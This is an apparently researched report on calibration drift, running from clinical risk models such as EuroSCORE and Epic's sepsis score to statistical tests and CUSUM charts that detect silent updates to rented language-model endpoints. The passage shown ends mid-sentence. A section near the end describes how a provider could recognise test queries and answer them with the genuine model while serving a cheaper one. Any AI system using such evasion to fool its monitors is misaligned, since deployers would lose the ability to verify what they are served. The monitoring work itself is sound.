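Surgeons in many countries had published evidence of the problem before a replacement arrived, 13 years after the original. For *EuroSCORE II*, Nashef, Roques and colleagues (2012) collected data on 22,381 patients at 154 hospitals in 43 countries over 12 weeks in 2010. The original logistic formula predicted that 7.57% of these patients would die, but only 3.9% did. In a group of patients held back for testing, the new model predicted a mortality of 3.95%, and the actual figure was 4.18%. Its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.75 to 0.8 for the old versions, so the main gain was in calibration. A third version now exists, according to *Risk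 Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*.

### Kidney injury

EuroSCORE is a single formula, so its history can't show whether another kind of model would have stayed calibrated longer. Sharon Davis and other researchers tested this in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They used 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models of the risk that a patient's kidneys would suddenly fail in hospital. Some were regressions and others were machine-learning models, including a random forest and a neural network. The researchers then checked all seven against admissions in each of the next nine years.

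Discrimination remained stable in every model, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but all of them came to overpredict the risk of kidney injury. Its incidence had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that kept predicting the 2003 average would have overstated the risk by about a quarter by 2012. Overprediction grew over time in the regressions but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. The growing overprediction was closely linked to the falling rate of kidney injury. Differences in how the models drifted coincided with changes in how strongly each patient characteristic was associated with kidney injury.

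In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), Davis repeated the comparison for death within 30 days of admission. One of the regressions, which used a penalty to keep its coefficients small, drifted about as little as the random forest. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that machine learning protects against drift in general.

### Refitting on a schedule

The developers of QRISK, a British model of cardiovascular risk, update it every year with recent data. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) contrast this with EuroSCORE, whose developers updated it when they had the opportunity. Yearly updating takes more resources but leaves less time for errors to build up.

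It doesn't remove them entirely. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome becomes steadily more or less common during five years of data collection, a model fitted to those data matches the middle of the period, not the end. In the British and Irish heart surgery data, mortality fell by about 0.13 percentage points a year. A lag of two and a half years would have produced an average prediction of about 3.1% when the true figure was 2.8%, a much smaller error than EuroSCORE's 4.8 points.

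A fixed schedule also works well only if drift arrives at a fairly even pace. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, instead recalibrated only when monitoring software detected worse calibration. They trained three models on surgeries at Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2013, to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and followed them until 2023. The software triggered 12 recalibrations: two for the mortality model, four for pneumonia and six for readmission. Eight of the 12 came in 2014, the year after training, and 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic began. Yearly refitting would have been too slow in those two years and mostly unnecessary in the others.

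### Drift between groups of patients

Davis and colleagues mainly studied whether a model that performs equally well for two groups of patients continues to do so. Using data on 1,739,666 surgical cases, they compared performance by sex and by self-reported race every quarter.

All three models were more accurate for women than for men from the start, and the gap grew when the models were not updated. Recalibration returned the gap to about its original size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the mortality model and had no effect on it in the pneumonia model. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap that had opened between them.

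The pneumonia model's calibration, by contrast, worsened for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between them narrowed without the estimates improving for either group. Recalibration then helped men more than women, which left a larger gap in later years than there would have been without it. Davis and colleagues think this probably happened because there were ten times as many operations on men, so men dominated the data used to recalibrate the model. They call the study exploratory, and they made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so the individual trends are less certain than the general finding that updating can narrow or widen a gap.

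A deployer that fits one recalibration map to all its requests runs the same risk. The most common kind of request will largely determine the map, so it may not correct the miscalibration an update causes in rarer kinds.

### Does calibration fail first?

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to differences between places and changes over time. The heart surgery and kidney injury studies support the conclusion about changes over time. Part of the reason is that AUROC, which measures discrimination, depends only on how the model ranks patients.

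Discrimination didn't fail at all in these studies during about a decade of follow-up, so saying that calibration fails "first" is misleading if it suggests that discrimination fails later. The studies show that AUROC is a poor way to detect lost calibration, but they are not evidence that lost calibration gives early warning of anything else.

The evidence is more mixed when a model moves to a new place. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports that one thyroid cancer model kept an AUROC of nearly 0.90 at a second location, while its calibration slope fell to 0.304 and it overpredicted risk by about 60%. But Van Calster and colleagues also describe a test of 104 cardiovascular models on new patients, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. About a third of that drop arose because the new patients were more alike and therefore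 harder to rank, and the rest was a real loss of discrimination.

In another of their examples, a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when researchers compared patients who were similar in age, symptoms and other characteristics, and whose scans had similar priority and came from similar machines. The model had been relying on clues such as the type of scanner. It would probably lose its ability to rank cases in a hospital where those clues were related to fractures differently.

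Lost calibration doesn't always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. AUROCs were stable, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium. Decision curve analysis, which weighs the benefit of treating patients who need it against the harm of treating those who don't, showed no change in the models' usefulness. A calibration shift does harm when it moves cases across the threshold at which someone acts.

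EuroSCORE's formula stayed the same for years, so it kept ranking patients by largely the same risk factors. Deployers of rented AI models have less reason to expect stable discrimination, because a silent update can replace the model that does the ranking. The firm Variance, for example, lost its usable confidence signal when it changed models.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The closest clinical parallel to a rented AI model is the Epic Sepsis Model, a proprietary score from Epic Systems, whose electronic health records hold about 41% of the US inpatient market. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and a redesigned version 2 in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version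 1.

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model performed much worse in practice than Epic had reported. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined 22 studies of Epic's predictive models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of the sepsis model. The pooled figure from outside studies was 0.65, and results at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. But Epic's index of patient deterioration had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 derived from Epic's own tests. Most of the studies did not report calibration measures, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence on whether the scores could be read as risks.

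*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Version 2 ranked patients better than version 1 at all four. To compare the sites, Wong and colleagues found the score at each one that would flag 60% of the patients who developed sepsis.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that flags 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged visits with sepsis |
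|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

At least 74% of flagged visits were false alarms at every site. The threshold varied from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. Some variation is expected, because each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients, and those patients differed. But even with this tuning, the same score did not mean the same thing at every site.

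Version 2 of the sepsis model still did not produce a probability. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on about 250,000 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals and tested it on 198,494 later visits. They warn that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Even at the highest cut-offs, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis. A cut-off of 9 best balanced missed cases against false alarms, and 11.4% of the patients who scored 9 or higher had sepsis.

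The expected calibration error was 0.05, or 5 percentage points, which is more than the 2.9% of visits that involved sepsis. An error that size would be minor for a model that is right about half the time, but when the outcome is rare, it can be larger than the risk.

The results also depended on how sepsis was defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same visits and found sepsis rates of 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.9%, with AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94. A score calibrated to the broadest definition would overstate the risk under the narrowest by a factor of about two and a half. Similarly, if an AI deployer's reviewers change what they count as a correct answer, the calibration figures will change even though the model has not.

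### Comparing clinical drift with silent updates

Like a firm that rents a language model, a hospital that uses Epic's model depends on a tool that someone else designed, and the supplier's performance figures come from other people's cases. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run such a tool silently on their own patients before acting on its scores, as Dutta and colleagues did. Deployers can test a new AI model the same way, but only if they know it is new.

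Finding out which scores were right also takes a lot of work in both settings. Studies of this size have to identify sepsis by automated rules, whose results don't always match the judgment of a doctor who reads the full record. Dutta and colleagues checked their rules by hand on only 35 records.

Clinical drift usually comes from changes in the patients, while a silent update comes from the supplier. EuroSCORE lost calibration over years, but a silent update can change a model overnight. Clinical drift can also be abrupt. Davis and colleagues recount that alerts from a sepsis model rose by 43% early in the pandemic, and the model had to be switched off for a time. Hospital staff knew about the pandemic, however, whereas a silent update is unannounced. It is more like a laboratory switching to a different test kit and reporting the results under the old name. Jenkins and colleagues cite research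 in which changes in how predictors were measured upset calibration in nine real examples.

Scheduled refitting works less well for sudden changes than for gradual drift. Under gradual drift, a model refitted every year is never more than a year's drift out of date. If a silent update arrives at a random point between two yearly refits, the recalibration map will be off by the full effect of the update for six months on average. Older data are also less useful after a sudden change. Data from last year's surgical patients can still help recalibrate a model for this year's, but answers collected before an update may not reflect how the current model behaves.

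The direction of the error is also harder to predict for AI models. In the heart surgery and kidney injury studies, outcomes became less common and the models overestimated risk, so a doctor who knew the trend could guess which way the estimates were wrong. A new AI model may be more or less confident than its predecessor, and more or less accurate.

Hospitals also knew about Epic's switch to version 2, because the new version had its own number and they chose when to adopt it. Wong and colleagues could compare both versions on the same patients because the four health systems they studied kept version 1 running in the background after version 2 took over the alerts. A deployer can't do this after a silent update, because the endpoint no longer serves the old model.

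A deployer that rents a model can, however, send the new version the same questions it sent the old one. Running EuroSCORE again on a patient from 2001 would only return the same number, and nobody could repeat the operation with the surgical methods of 2011 to see whether the patient would now survive. The deployer can keep a replay set, a collection of past inputs with known correct answers, and send it again whenever it suspects a change. If the deployer also keeps its prompt and settings the same, a shift in the results larger than the normal variation between runs points to a change in the service.

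## Can an outsider detect a model change without knowing the right answers?

An outsider can detect many model changes from the outputs alone, in some cases for less than a dollar a year per endpoint. The methods compare current responses with earlier ones, so nobody has to check whether an answer is right. An alarm therefore shows that the outputs changed, but not whether the confidence estimates still match accuracy. The estimates can also stop matching accuracy without triggering an alarm.

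Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test. Let P be the distribution of responses that an endpoint gave in a reference period, and Q the distribution it gives today. The null hypothesis is

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every test prompt x and every response y

The tester has only samples from P and Q, and rejects the hypothesis that P and Q are the same when the samples differ by more than chance would explain. A good test has high power, meaning it usually detects a real change, and rarely raises a false alarm. A false-alarm rate that suits a single audit is too high for monitoring. At the usual 5% level, an hourly test would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed (8,760 × 0.05). One solution is a stricter threshold, such as the 12 standard deviations that Chauvin and colleagues required. *Behavioral Fingerprints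 for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses a running measure of evidence that remains valid however often the tester checks it.

### Why an unchanged model gives varying results

Much of the variation in answers to identical requests is deliberate, because the software normally draws each token at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but identical requests can still get different answers.

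Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation to rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order changes with the number of requests in a batch, because the software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. A customer can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random. The lab also found evidence against a common explanation, that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

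Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how far this moves token probabilities. They ran four open-weight models 50 times on the same questions, with other questions in the batch. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely moved, while those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. The reason lies in how a model turns its internal scores, called logits, into probabilities. With two candidate tokens and logits z₁ and z₂,

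p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × change in (z₁ − z₂)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so the same rounding noise moves a probability of 0.5 about 25 times as far as one of 0.99. On the logit scale, the noise was about the same size at all probabilities. A deployer tracking token-based confidence over time should therefore compare log-odds, so that it can use the same noise allowance throughout. Fu and colleagues ran each model on a single GPU, so a commercial service that spreads requests over many machines probably varies more.

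Providers' own labels don't reliably show when a model's behavior has changed. With some responses, OpenAI has returned a code meant to identify the configuration that produced them. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by sending one fixed prompt to six model names at temperature zero. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and even the pinned snapshots returned dozens. A deployer that treated each new code as a new model would therefore get frequent alarms. Many of those alarms may be false, because OpenAI has not documented exactly what the code covers and many configurations may behave alike.

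### Comparing samples of text

Gao and colleagues' test needs only text. The tester sends each of about 25 prompts ten times in the reference period and ten times today, then measures how similar the responses are. Their preferred measure counts the positions at which two responses have the same token:

k(y, u) = number of positions i where yᵢ = uᵢ

The distance between the two periods, known as the maximum mean discrepancy, is

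distance = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2E[k(y, u)]

Here y and y′ are two reference responses to the same prompt, u and u′ are two of today's, and E is the average over such pairs. If nothing has changed, responses from different periods are as similar as responses from the same period, and the distance is zero on average. Suppose a model used to answer "yes" to a question 80% of the time and now does so 60% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two of today's match with probability 0.52, and a reference answer matches one of today's with probability 0.56. So the distance is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

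A permutation test shows whether a distance is larger than chance would produce. The tester pools the responses, then repeatedly shuffles them into two groups and recalculates the distance. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one.

With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code when the test prompts were Wikipedia passages, which suggests that a tester doesn't need to guess which subject an update concerns. But in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the method's power stayed below 20% for smaller models quantized to 8 bits. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than guessing at telling a quantized model from the original.

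### Tracking log probabilities

A log probability carries more information than a token drawn at random, so Chauvin and colleagues' test needs far less output. It has five steps:

1. Send the prompt "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates.
2. Repeat this N times in each period. The laboratory tests used N = 10.
3. If a candidate is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest log probability on that list.
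4. Average each token's log probability within each period.
5. Take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages, and run a permutation test on it.

With n tokens, and with āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ as the averages for token i in the two periods, the statistic is

S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

For example, if three tokens average −0.40, −1.60 and −2.50 in the reference period and −0.55, −1.30 and −2.60 today, the absolute differences are 0.15, 0.30 and 0.10, and their mean, S, is 0.183. Whether 0.183 is large depends on how much the endpoint normally fluctuates, which the shuffling accounts for.

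A single letter works as a prompt because fine-tuning or quantization usually alters weights throughout the model, which affects its output even on unrelated inputs. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point. The test would miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that shortens answers during busy hours.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it, deleting weights or adding random noise. The changes range from barely perceptible to drastic. They applied it to five open-weight models and compared three tests: their own, Gao and colleagues' comparison of texts, and an accuracy test on 100 algebra questions. They scored each test by AUROC, which measures how well it separates altered models from unaltered ones.

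| Test | AUROC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities for "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Comparison of texts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The costs assume sending each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1 prices, so collecting ten new responses per prompt takes ten hours. The intervals for log probabilities and algebra overlap, so it is clearer that the log-probability test is cheaper than that it is more accurate. The text comparison did badly partly because many of the changes were tiny. It reliably detected weight deletion only when half the weights were gone, whereas the log-probability test detected the loss of one in a thousand.

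### Prompts on the border

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* gets similar sensitivity from text alone by using border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied for first place. At temperature T the probability of the first of two tokens is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂)/T)

Suppose the two logits are equal, so p is 0.5, and an update raises z₁ by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, p becomes 0.5025, and detecting the difference would take many thousands of samples. At a temperature of 0.001, p becomes 0.99995, so a model that used to choose each token half the time now almost always chooses the first. If z₁ had started 2 above the other logit, the low temperature would have made the first token practically certain both before and after the update, and the test would not have detected the change.

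Rounding makes some logits equal in practice, although exact ties should almost never occur in theory. Small fluctuations in serving can also tip a near tie either way. The tester finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Three draws from an even tie all agree a quarter of the time, so this catches three-quarters of the evenly tied prompts. The tester then collects 50 reference responses for each of five border inputs, and later sends each input three times per check.

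Three matching responses to one prompt are only weak evidence of a model change, because a prompt that is still evenly tied between two responses will produce three matches a quarter of the time. Five prompts together give much stronger evidence, because if all of them are still evenly tied, the chance that every one gives three matching responses is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, this method had an AUROC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The closest text-only rival, Gao and colleagues' test at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67, about 30 times as much. However, border inputs are specific to a model, so after a change the old ones may no longer be tied and the tester has to search again. This adds little cost, since setting up an endpoint cost less than half a cent on average. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* avoids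 the repeated search by using the same ordinary prompts for every endpoint.

### Fingerprints from simple choices

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for relays, companies that resell access to other providers' models and might substitute a cheaper one. The tester asks the model to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour from a list. Different models favour different options when they choose "at random", so the frequencies work as a fingerprint. The tester collects 1,000 responses to each of five prompts from a trusted endpoint, and later 50 to each from the relay.

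For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the observed count O in every category with the count E expected if both endpoints had the same frequencies:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

This gives five p-values, p₁ to p₅. The Cauchy combination test merges them into one:

T = (1/5) × Σ tan[π(0.5 − pⱼ)]

combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

The formula gives great weight to a single very small p-value. If the five values are 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, T is 63.5 and the combined p-value is 0.005, although the plain average of the five is 0.44. This is useful when, for example, two models tend to pick different numbers but the same colours.

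Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, and their test detected most of them reliably. For four models that they examined more closely, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048. Swapping one named model for another is a much larger change than most changes in TinyChange, so these results don't show that this test is more sensitive than the others.

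The fingerprints can also help when only some requests go to a substitute model. In simulations, Miao and colleagues used them to estimate the share of those requests. With an even split between the two models, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 50 responses per prompt and below 2 points with 500. This estimate could help a deployer that suspects a routing fault, if it has fingerprints of the models involved.

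A deployer worried about silent updates can compare the model's current responses with ones it collected earlier. It has no separate trusted endpoint to use as the reference, because the official endpoint may itself have changed.

### What an alarm means

None of these tests can identify the cause of a change. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and altered only its settings, the test often raised an alarm. Requiring answers in a structured data format, or adding an instruction to answer directly, triggered an alarm in at least 99% of audits of DeepSeek Flash. This matters a great deal for a relay's reputation, since the relay may be serving the right model. A deployer has less reason to treat such an alarm as false, because an altered system prompt can also change the model's confidence estimates.

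A change in hardware can also look like a change in the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the effect is strongest in models that reason at length before answering, because a rounding difference at an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and affect accuracy. An alarm caused by hardware may therefore still deserve attention.

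With an open-weight model, a deployer can partly distinguish a model change from a hardware change. Miao and Fang (2025), in *User-side Model Consistency Monitoring for Open Source Large Language Models Inference Services*, collected a model's responses to 1,000 prompts and ran them through their own copy of the model. They scored each response by how close its tokens came to being the copy's first choice, with 1 as a perfect match. When the same model ran on a different type of GPU, nearly all responses scored above 0.9. The scores distinguished these responses from those of smaller or more heavily quantized models. The method can't work for a closed model, because the deployer has no copy to compare with.

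The link between changed outputs and lost calibration is even weaker. If a test showed that the endpoint still gave the same answers with the same confidence, equally often, to every question the deployer asks, calibration on those questions could not have changed, because whether an answer is right depends only on the question and the answer. Real tests examine much less than this, and the response to a prompt like "x" doesn't directly show how a model handles an insurance claim.

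A test can miss a change in calibration even on the prompts it uses. Suppose that half of a model's responses to a question are "A, 90" and half are "B, 60", where the number is the stated confidence. After an update, half are "A, 60" and half are "B, 90". If A is the right answer, the model now states higher confidence when it is wrong. But each letter and each number still appears in half of the responses. Gao and colleagues' position-by-position measure depends only on those shares, so the distance it gives between the two versions is zero.

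The most sensitive tests probably make the opposite error more often, raising an alarm when a change does no harm. The log-probability and border-input tests can often detect a single step of fine-tuning, which would rarely matter to a deployer. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure only moderately predicted differences in accuracy on programming problems (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of models produced very different text but were about equally accurate, often because both failed almost every problem in different ways. The measure may predict differences in calibration less well, since calibration also depends on the confidence figures.

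### Comparing the confidence estimates

A more relevant check is to send a fixed set of the deployer's own prompts and compare the confidence estimates. The deployer picks several hundred past requests that represent its work, and records the model's answer and confidence for each. Later it sends them again with the same instructions and settings. For each prompt it calculates

d = logit(new confidence) − logit(old confidence)

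and averages the results. To test whether the average differs from zero, it can flip the sign of each d at random, many times, and see how often the shuffled average is as large as the real one. (A stated confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the deployer needs to cap such figures first, for example at 99.5%.) It should also run the whole set on two or three ordinary days beforehand, to learn how much the average moves when nothing has changed.

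An average can hide changes that cancel out, so the deployer should compare the whole distribution as well. A standard measure is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

D = max over c of |F_old(c) − F_new(c)|

Here F(c) is the share of answers with a confidence of c or less. If 30% of answers used to exceed the threshold for automatic acceptance and 45% do now, D is at least 0.15. The deployer can also see from these two shares how its workload would change.

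This check would catch only one of the two updates that could have hurt the insurance firm in the earlier example. One update doubled the raw log-odds, so an answer that used to get a confidence of 0.95 now gets 0.997, which is easy to see. The other made the answers worse but left the confidence figures the same, so comparing them would show no change. The check would also have shown little change when Ni and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, because the training raised accuracy by 13 percentage points but barely moved the stated confidence.

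Comparing the answers as well closes part of this gap. An answer that hasn't changed is exactly as right or wrong as it was before, so accuracy on the fixed prompts can't move by more than the share of answers that changed. In the mathematics example, at least 13% of the answers must have changed. The same reasoning puts a limit on the average overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy:

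|change in overconfidence| ≤ |change in mean confidence| + share of answers that changed

If 20 of 500 answers change, accuracy on those prompts can move by at most 4 percentage points. If mean confidence also rises by 1 point, average overconfidence has moved by at most 5 points. The deployer can calculate this limit without knowing any of the right answers. The limit applies only to the average, so a larger error could still affect one range of confidence or one type of case. It is also less useful for long answers, because their wording varies from run to run and someone has to decide which differences count.

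If the limit is too wide to be reassuring, the deployer needs to know which answers are right. A rise in confidence may reflect an improved model or mere overconfidence, and the deployer can't tell which from the outputs alone. The deployer can tell by testing the model on the replay sets mentioned earlier, whose prompts have known answers.

The check costs far more than sending "x". If each of 500 prompts takes 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, one run costs $2.70 at the GPT-4.1 prices above. Weekly runs would cost about $140 a year, and hourly runs more than $23,000. It is sensible to run a cheap test every hour and the full comparison after each alarm, with an occasional scheduled run in case the cheap test misses something. Chauvin and colleagues likewise see their method as a first step that triggers closer investigation.

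### Limited access and evasion

A deployer can use only the tests that its endpoint allows. Fewer than a quarter of the endpoints on OpenRouter return the log probabilities needed for tracking, and providers can restrict access further. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests impossible by that route.

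A provider could also recognise test queries and treat them differently. An hourly request containing only the letter "x" is easy to spot, and so are questions from public benchmarks. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could send such queries to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no set of test prompts can detect a change if the provider knows the prompts and has tuned its new model to answer them as the old one did. Chauvin and colleagues think the risk to a provider's reputation would discourage such evasion. A provider doing routine maintenance has little reason to evade tests.

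A deployer's own past requests are harder to single out because they look like the rest of its traffic, but they carry a different risk. Some providers save money by storing responses and returning them when a similar request arrives, and Gao and colleagues note that Fireworks disclosed such a system. A stored response from before an update would make the new model look unchanged. The deployer can reduce this risk by regularly adding new requests to the set, although each one needs a reference response from before the change. Only the provider could prove which model produced an answer.

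## How can checks against known outcomes show that calibration has been lost?

Outputs alone don't show which answers are right, so a deployer has to check some answers to know whether its confidence estimates are still calibrated. The insurance firm in the earlier example might have a clerk review a random sample of the claims it accepted automatically and mark each one right or wrong. These outcome labels can arrive late or be misleading, but suppose for now that they are prompt and correct.

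The simplest check compares the number of errors in the sample with the number that the confidence estimates predict. If O is the observed number of errors, then

r = (O − E) / √V, where E = Σ(1 − c) and V = Σ c(1 − c)

and r should lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. For 100 claims with a stated confidence of 0.909, E is 9.1 and √V is 2.9, so 15 or more errors would be a warning. After the silent update in the example, the sample would contain about 24 errors, and the firm would almost certainly notice.

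### Why repeated tests mislead

A firm that watches for silent updates has to test calibration repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (Ebrahim, 2026) describes a test that sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and compares observed with expected events in each group. The test needs only a few running totals per group, so a hospital can update it as patients arrive. In a simulation, one test at any given time had the intended false-alarm rate of about 5%, but testing ten times and acting on the first rejection raised the rate to 21%.

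Ten tests on separate data would have had a higher false-alarm rate, 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. Ebrahim's tests tended to agree because each one included all the earlier patients. Running each of these ten tests at the 0.5% level lowered the overall rate to 3%. But this fix works only if the number of tests is known in advance, and a deployer that plans to monitor a model for as long as it uses it doesn't know that number.

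Checking after every new observation makes false alarms still more likely. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments in which nothing had any effect. Researchers who watched an ordinary p-value throughout data collection would have found a false effect in about 35% of them. With enough data, such a test will raise a false alarm even if the model never changes. Monitoring methods therefore replace the 5% significance level with a guarantee that accounts for repeated checks, such as a long average wait between false alarms or a limit on the chance of ever having one.

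### A running sum of evidence

Factories have used cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts since the 1950s to detect small, lasting changes in a process. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) adapts the chart to monitor calibration. The adapted chart needs only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so a deployer can use it without access to the model.

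The user first chooses a loss of calibration that would be important to detect quickly. If c is the stated confidence, the chart's alternative is that the true probability of a right answer is

g(c) = δc^γ / (δc^γ + (1 − c)^γ)

This is simpler on the log-odds scale:

logit(g(c)) = ln δ + γ × logit(c)

ln δ is the calibration intercept and γ is the calibration slope. If δ = 1 and γ = 1/2, the slope has halved and the estimates are too extreme. If δ = 1/2 and γ = 1, the odds of a right answer are half the stated odds at every level of confidence.

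Each checked answer then gets a score W, the logarithm of how much more probable the outcome is under the alternative than under perfect calibration:

W = ln[g(c) / c] if the answer is right

W = ln[(1 − g(c)) / (1 − c)] if it is wrong

The chart adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t)

While the model is calibrated, the average score is negative and S stays near zero. Without the reset at zero, a long period of good calibration would push S far below zero, and S would take a long time to climb back after an update.

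The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, which Franck and colleagues find by simulation. At every step, the software simulates 5,000 sets of outcomes as if the stated probabilities were exactly right, and calculates S for each. It sets the limit so that only a small share of these simulated sums exceeds it, then discards those sums and continues from the others. With a share of 0.5%, a calibrated model should produce a false alarm every 200 steps on average. The limit changes with the cases because S varies differently over a run of very confident answers than over a run of uncertain ones.

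Franck and colleagues tested the charts on simulated forecasts, one case at a time.

| State of the forecasts | Average checks to an alarm | A tenth of alarms came within | Nine-tenths came within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated (chart for doubled odds) | 234 | 41 | 507 |
| Calibrated (chart for doubled slope) | 225 | 40 | 497 |
| True odds double the stated odds | 37 | 8 | 76 |
| True odds half the stated odds | 38 | 13 | 76 |
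| Slope doubled | 43 | 26 | 72 |
| Slope halved | 28 | 8 | 57 |

The chart reacts quickly, but its false-alarm rate is high for practical use. A firm that checks ten answers a day would get a false alarm about every four weeks. The time to a false alarm also varied widely, and a tenth of the false alarms came within about 40 checks. These tests favoured the method in one respect, because each chart was designed to detect exactly the change that was present.

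A test on images was closer to real use. Franck and colleagues trained a neural network to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any birds or aeroplanes, then recalibrated its confidence. They set a much stricter false-alarm limit of 1 in 100,000 at each step. The chart raised no alarm for 3,500 images. Birds and aeroplanes then made up half of the images, and the chart raised an alarm 33 images later. Two of the four charts, each designed for a different change, detected the problem. A deployer that doesn't know how an update will affect calibration should run several charts, even though each one adds false alarms.

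The method extends a chart that Stefan Steiner and other statisticians published in 2000 for monitoring surgeons. Their chart corresponds to fixing γ at 1. If p is a patient's predicted risk of death and the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds, a death adds ln[2 / (1 + p)] and a survival adds ln[1 / (1 + p)]. The death of a patient with a 5% risk adds 0.64, while the death of one with a 50% risk adds 0.29, so surgeons aren't penalized for taking difficult cases. Steiner's chart tests the surgeon on the assumption that the risk model is right, whereas the calibration chart tests the model. The calculation can't distinguish a change in the surgeon's performance from an error in the risk model, so an outdated model such as EuroSCORE would make the surgeon's chart too lenient.

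### The claims example

After the silent update, the insurance firm's calibration slope fell from 1 to 0.5, so a chart with δ = 1 and γ = 1/2 looks for exactly the right change. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.909 has a true probability of 0.759 under the alternative. A right answer adds ln(0.759 / 0.909) = −0.180 to the sum, and an error adds ln(0.241 / 0.091) = 0.969. The average change per checked claim is

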